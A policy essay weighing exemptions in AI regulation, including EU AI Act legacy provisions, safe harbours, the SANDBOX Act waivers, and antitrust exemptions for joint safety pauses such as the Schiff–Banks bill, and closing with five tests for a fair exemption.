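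Large companies gain more from a long exemption than start-ups do, because they can usually raise money more cheaply. If a duty costs $20 million a year, a permanent exemption is worth $400 million at a 5% discount rate, and a three-year exemption is worth $54 million. Investors in a risky start-up might want a 20% return, and at that rate the permanent exemption is worth only $100 million and the three-year one $42 million. Short, early relief is therefore a good way to help newcomers. A start-up that paid nothing in its first year, $10 million in its second and the full $20 million a year after that would save about $24 million at the 20% rate, nearly a quarter of the duty's whole cost.

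### Products already on the market

Article 111 of the EU AI Act contains several legacy exemptions. One gives providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. If compliance costs $20 million a year, the two-year delay is worth about $35 million. But the exemption applies to the model rather than the provider, and models become outdated quickly. A developer that replaces its old model after a year gets about half the benefit, because the replacement has to comply from the start.

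The exemption for high-risk systems could last much longer. A system already in use when the high-risk rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. Amendments in 2026 postponed the rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, which gives companies more time to release systems that qualify for the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but other unchanged systems have no deadline.

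There is a reasonable argument for exempting systems already in use. A hospital may have lawfully bought a system from a company that no longer has the records the new rules require. Rebuilding the system could cost more than it is worth, and withdrawing it could harm patients. This supports a temporary exemption while the hospital finds a replacement, but not a permanent one.

American air pollution law shows how exemptions for incumbents can go wrong. The Clean Air Act of 1970 set national emission standards for new and modified plants and left most existing ones to the states. In 1977 Congress added New Source Review, a permit process for new plants and for major changes to old ones. *Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins 2006) explains why legislators like rules that depend on a plant's age. Building pollution controls into a new plant is often cheaper than adding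 them to an old one. Changing the rules after someone has invested also seems unfair. And existing plants, unlike unbuilt ones, have owners who can lobby.

Stavins warned that such rules can keep old plants running. Suppose electricity from an old plant costs $40 per megawatt-hour, and a new plant could produce it for $36, including construction. The owner would replace the old plant. But if the law requires controls that add $8 to the new plant's costs, its electricity costs $44 and the owner keeps the old one. Pollution may then be higher than with no rule, if the new plant would have been cleaner even without the controls.

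The evidence supports only part of this. *Differential Environmental Regulation* (Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue, 1993) studied 44 electric utilities between 1969 and 1983. It found that the rules raised the average age of the utilities' equipment, but it found no statistically significant increase in emissions as a result. *The Unintended Disincentive in the Clean Air Act* (List, Millimet and McHone, 2004) found that New Source Review discouraged companies in New York State from modifying existing factories, but found little evidence that it changed how often dirty ones closed. *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2012) found that power plants at greater risk of enforcement cut capital spending, with no clear change in operating costs or emissions.

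The exemption probably kept old equipment in use longer, but it is less clear that it made the air dirtier. The exemption could still have harmed competition, because new plants had to pay for controls that old ones avoided.

Power plants can run for decades, but few AI companies would keep selling a 2025 model just to avoid a safety duty. The comparison fits better where customers rarely replace their software, or where a developer can keep improving an exempt system. Power companies argued for years about whether work on an old plant was routine maintenance or a major change. Similarly, an AI company could add new data and tools to an old system and claim that its design had not significantly changed. Setting an end date for every exemption would limit how long a company could benefit from that argument.

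### Certificates and waivers

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. An early version of California's SB 813, a bill introduced in 2025, would have given developers a defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage if an approved private body had certified their AI. A developer could have kept this defence for as long as its AI stayed certified.

The argument for a safe harbour is that it gives companies a reason to submit to outside scrutiny before the law requires it. For a company with a 1% chance each year of losing a $2 billion lawsuit, the protection is worth $20 million a year, even without counting legal fees. An entrant waiting for its first certificate would remain exposed to the same lawsuits, which would be a large disadvantage while assessors are scarce.

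Anthropic argues in its June framework that complying with a federal safety law should not give a company immunity, a safe harbour or even a presumption that it isn't liable under state law. Its position deserves some weight, because Anthropic would probably find certification easier than most of its rivals. A milder rule would let a court treat a certificate as evidence of care, but not if the developer had hidden a bad test result. Virginia has been more cautious, with a recent law that tells officials to study whether a system of independent verifiers would work and imposes no requirements on developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

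A waiver suspends a specific rule for one company. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, would let AI companies apply for waivers from federal regulations that impede a product. Each waiver would last two years, and a company could renew it up to four times, for ten years in all. At a 10% annual discount rate, a waiver that saved a company $20 million a year would have a present value of $35 million for one term and $123 million for the full ten years.

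Supporters of waivers argue that agencies wrote many rules before anyone had imagined these AI products, and that a supervised trial can show whether a rule still has a purpose. Start-ups could apply too, but a large company has more lawyers to prepare applications and renewals. Officials could reduce this advantage by publishing each waiver and giving the same terms to any company that meets the same conditions. If the trial goes well, the agency should change the rule for everyone instead of renewing one company's waiver for a decade.

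Expiry dates are less helpful for the duties themselves. DLA Piper describes a June 2026 discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan in which the duties to publish safety frameworks and undergo outside audits would have ended after three years. That would not have favoured incumbents, since the duties would have ended for everyone. But the public would have lost the protection unless Congress voted to continue it, even if models had become more dangerous.

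### Gaps in definitions

A large company can also avoid a duty if the law defines it narrowly. Anthropic's proposed framework would require a system card when a developer deploys a sufficiently capable model "for general access". A model offered only to chosen partners, or used only for the company's own research, would not need one. The developer would have to cover partner models, and any substantially riskier internal ones, in a report at least every six months. This would mostly delay reporting rather than prevent it, but AI can change considerably in six months.

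The narrow definition lets developers try a model with a few partners first, which can reveal problems before public release, and saves them from wasting time on a system card for every internal experiment. However, it helps incumbents more than entrants. A start-up usually has to sell its model to survive, while a large company can profit from a model it never sells, for example by using it to develop the next one.

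SB 53 leaves another gap for developer D, the $200 billion company that fine-tunes someone else's model. Such gaps have no expiry date, and usually nobody has had to justify them. A legislator could look for them by listing the most capable system at each of the largest companies, released or not, and checking what the law would require for each one now.

### Agreeing to slow down

The most disputed exemption is from competition law. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that AI companies should slow development so that safety work can keep up. According to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*, he asked for a narrow antitrust waiver to let competitors coordinate on safety, but lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies questioned whether it would strengthen the largest companies.

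American law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some of these, including agreements between competitors to fix prices or restrict output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. Both the government and private companies can sue, and companies that win can usually collect three times their losses.

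Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that labs should be allowed to cooperate more. A lab that spends extra months on safety may lose customers to one that doesn't, so all labs may hurry even if they would all prefer to slow down. Labs could also learn from each other's accidents, test each other's models and share computing power for safety work, which would help smaller labs. Felstead thinks courts would probably allow most of this, but a company's lawyers can't be sure, and an investigation is expensive even for a company that wins.

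A joint pause is riskier, and much depends on how the labs arrange it. Felstead works through four versions proposed by Alaga and Schuett:

1. Each lab decides for itself whether to pause. This is probably lawful because there is no agreement.
2. The labs sign a contract to pause when any of their models fails a danger test. A court could treat this as an agreement to restrict output and condemn it automatically.
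3. Each lab makes a separate agreement with the same auditor, and pauses when the auditor reports that any lab's model has failed. This could have the same effect as a contract between the labs, although an independent auditor and an objective test would help them argue for the rule of reason.
4. The government requires the pause. Complying with it would not break competition law.

Even the rule of reason may not protect a pause whose main benefit is safety. One expert polled for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) pointed to a Supreme Court case about the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had stopped its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe work. The court rejected that defence in 1978 because competition law does not let companies decide that competition itself is dangerous. AI companies would have a similar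 problem if they defended a pause by arguing that a race is unsafe.

AI developers already face this legal risk. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports a new lawsuit alleging that leading AI developers coordinated to slow progress.

### Is it a cartel?

Opponents say that the companies want permission to form a cartel. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, told the companies to stop pretending that competition law has to be suspended. Erick Erickson quotes him in a Townhall column that Erickson says Anthropic's Claude wrote almost entirely. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*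 and propose another way to organise safety talks.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* explains how AI labs could gain from slowing down together. The labs lose money partly because each has to keep spending on bigger models to avoid falling behind. If they all slow down, they can spend less without losing customers to each other. The article compares this with the 1930s, when the president of General Electric promoted trade associations to keep prices high, an idea that influenced the National Recovery Administration.

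Labs could plausibly have a financial motive for agreeing to pause. Suppose three labs each plan to spend $10 billion on their next model, and all agree to wait six months. At a 10% discount rate, delaying the spending would save each lab about $465 million, before counting lost sales. A lab that waited alone could lose far more than that to its competitors. A regulator therefore can't rely on the companies' own account of why they want to pause. The saving doesn't show that they invented the danger, however, since sincerely worried labs would save the same amount.

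A pause by the leaders wouldn't necessarily keep newcomers out. A lab that is six months behind could catch up while they waited. Customers would wait longer for better models, but the entrant would gain. The pause would protect incumbents only if it also held back companies that hadn't agreed to it. The leaders might achieve that through regulation, or by denying outsiders something they need, such as cloud computing, which Google sells to other companies while also developing its own models.

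The labs don't all ask for the same thing. In September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said its safety talks with Anthropic and Google needed no waiver. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* adds that those talks appeared to concern safety cooperation, not a general slowdown. Three weeks later, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Both accounts can be true, because sharing test results carries much less legal risk than agreeing to delay a product.

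### The Schiff–Banks bill

Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks had already introduced an exemption in July. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies share information and help each other address listed dangers, including weapons, loss of control over AI, and theft or copying of models by hostile countries. It would also let them agree to delay or limit AI development or release to reduce those dangers.

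Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence legislation earlier in the year. That legislation is still a bill, and in early December Congress had yet to publish the final version, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues for the bill and was written by people who helped develop the proposal, but it gives specific examples. Chinese labs use American models' answers to train their own. Because of competition law, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, have avoided discussing how to counter this. If one lab delayed a release to prevent copying, a Chinese lab could copy a similar model from another. Several labs might also want to give the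 government 90 days to test a model instead of 30, but each could fear losing business if it did so alone.

The bill has real safeguards. A company that claims the exemption in court would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of its conduct had another purpose. It would need internal controls on how it used shared information. Companies planning a joint delay would have to tell the Justice Department in advance which danger they were addressing and what they would restrict. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop them if they failed to prove their case, or if the delay would probably make the listed dangers worse overall.

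The exemption still poses several problems for entrants. It has no expiry date. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before a delay, but they wouldn't need its approval or have to wait for an answer. The department would have to keep the notice secret, so a start-up that lost access to a model might never learn why. The start-up could still sue over conduct outside the exemption, but it would have to find out about the agreement first.

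The wording on boycotts is more worrying. The bill says that the permission to share information doesn't allow price-fixing, dividing up markets or boycotts, but that sentence doesn't mention the separate permission for joint delays. The text also doesn't limit companies to delaying their own models. Two cloud companies could agree to deny computing power to a start-up and argue that they were only reducing a danger. They might fail to prove that this was their sole purpose, but the start-up could run out of money before a court decided. Congress could fix this by applying the ban on boycotts to both permissions and limiting the permission for joint delays to the participants' own systems.

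### Narrower options

Most experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce poll opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the competition agencies. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, so companies now have less guidance. In new guidelines, the agencies could say that sharing test methods and accident reports is normally acceptable, but sharing prices and release dates is not. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks that existing routes allow more joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

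A company can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter about a specific plan. The department can reply that it has no present intention to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Felstead suggests that AI labs may not have asked partly because they fear an unclear answer. Even a favourable letter doesn't bind the department for ever or stop private lawsuits. Just Security adds that reviews often take months, which is too slow for a newly discovered danger. A deadline of, say, two weeks for reviews of named safety activities would address the delay.

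Felstead would also amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993. The law requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to actual losses, rather than triple that amount, for companies that notify the government. It doesn't cover agreements to restrict output. Felstead would add an exception for pauses that are tied to a specific danger, have a time limit, and follow a transparent process that others can review.

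A government order might work even better for a pause, because it also binds companies that refuse to join. Emergency orders under the July version of the FRONTIER Act would also be temporary. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Commerce Secretary could renew it only with a fresh finding. The developer could challenge the order at a hearing where the Secretary would have to justify it. Governments can be slow or act on weak evidence, as the dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 showed, so companies would still need a lawful way to warn each other immediately.

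On balance, an exemption for sharing information about dangers seems justified, but one for joint delays seems justified only if an official approves each delay for a limited time. A warning about a flaw helps every developer that receives it, whereas a delay affects customers more and has a clearer financial benefit for the companies that agree to it.

### Five tests for an exemption

These tests apply to a start-up's relief from audits as well as to an incumbent's immunity from competition law.

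1. The law states the reason for the exemption, and the exemption covers only what that reason supports. "Existing users need time to replace the system" supports a transition period. It doesn't support letting the developer sell the same system to new customers for ten years.
2. It has an expiry date. A three-year limit cuts the value of a $20 million yearly saving from $200 million to about $50 million if the company can't renew the exemption, or to about $80 million if each renewal has a 50% chance.
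3. The company has to make a fresh case for renewal, with evidence from the period that has just ended. If officials don't respond in time, the exemption lapses. A short extension is reasonable where a sudden lapse would itself be dangerous.
4. Entrants can get it on the same terms. A legacy exemption fails this test by design, because a new company can't have had a product on sale before it existed, so it needs an especially early end date. A safety group that shares warnings under a competition-law exemption should have to admit any developer that can keep them confidential. The Frontier Model Forum has no start-ups among its members.
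5. A company loses the exemption when its model turns out to have a covered dangerous capability. For joint safety work, where danger is the reason for cooperating, the company should instead lose protection for any agreement that makes the danger worse or restricts more than it has to.

The third test can put useful exemptions at risk. A 2015 law lets companies share warnings about cyberattacks without breaching competition law, and DLA Piper noted in June that the law's protections would expire at the end of the fiscal year unless Congress acted. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would have extended the law through fiscal 2035. According to ArcaMax, a long-term renewal had been delayed partly by political objections to the government's cybersecurity agency, which had little to do with whether companies should warn each other. A legislature can reduce this risk by letting an independent agency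 renew an exemption once, for no more than a year, after publishing its evidence.
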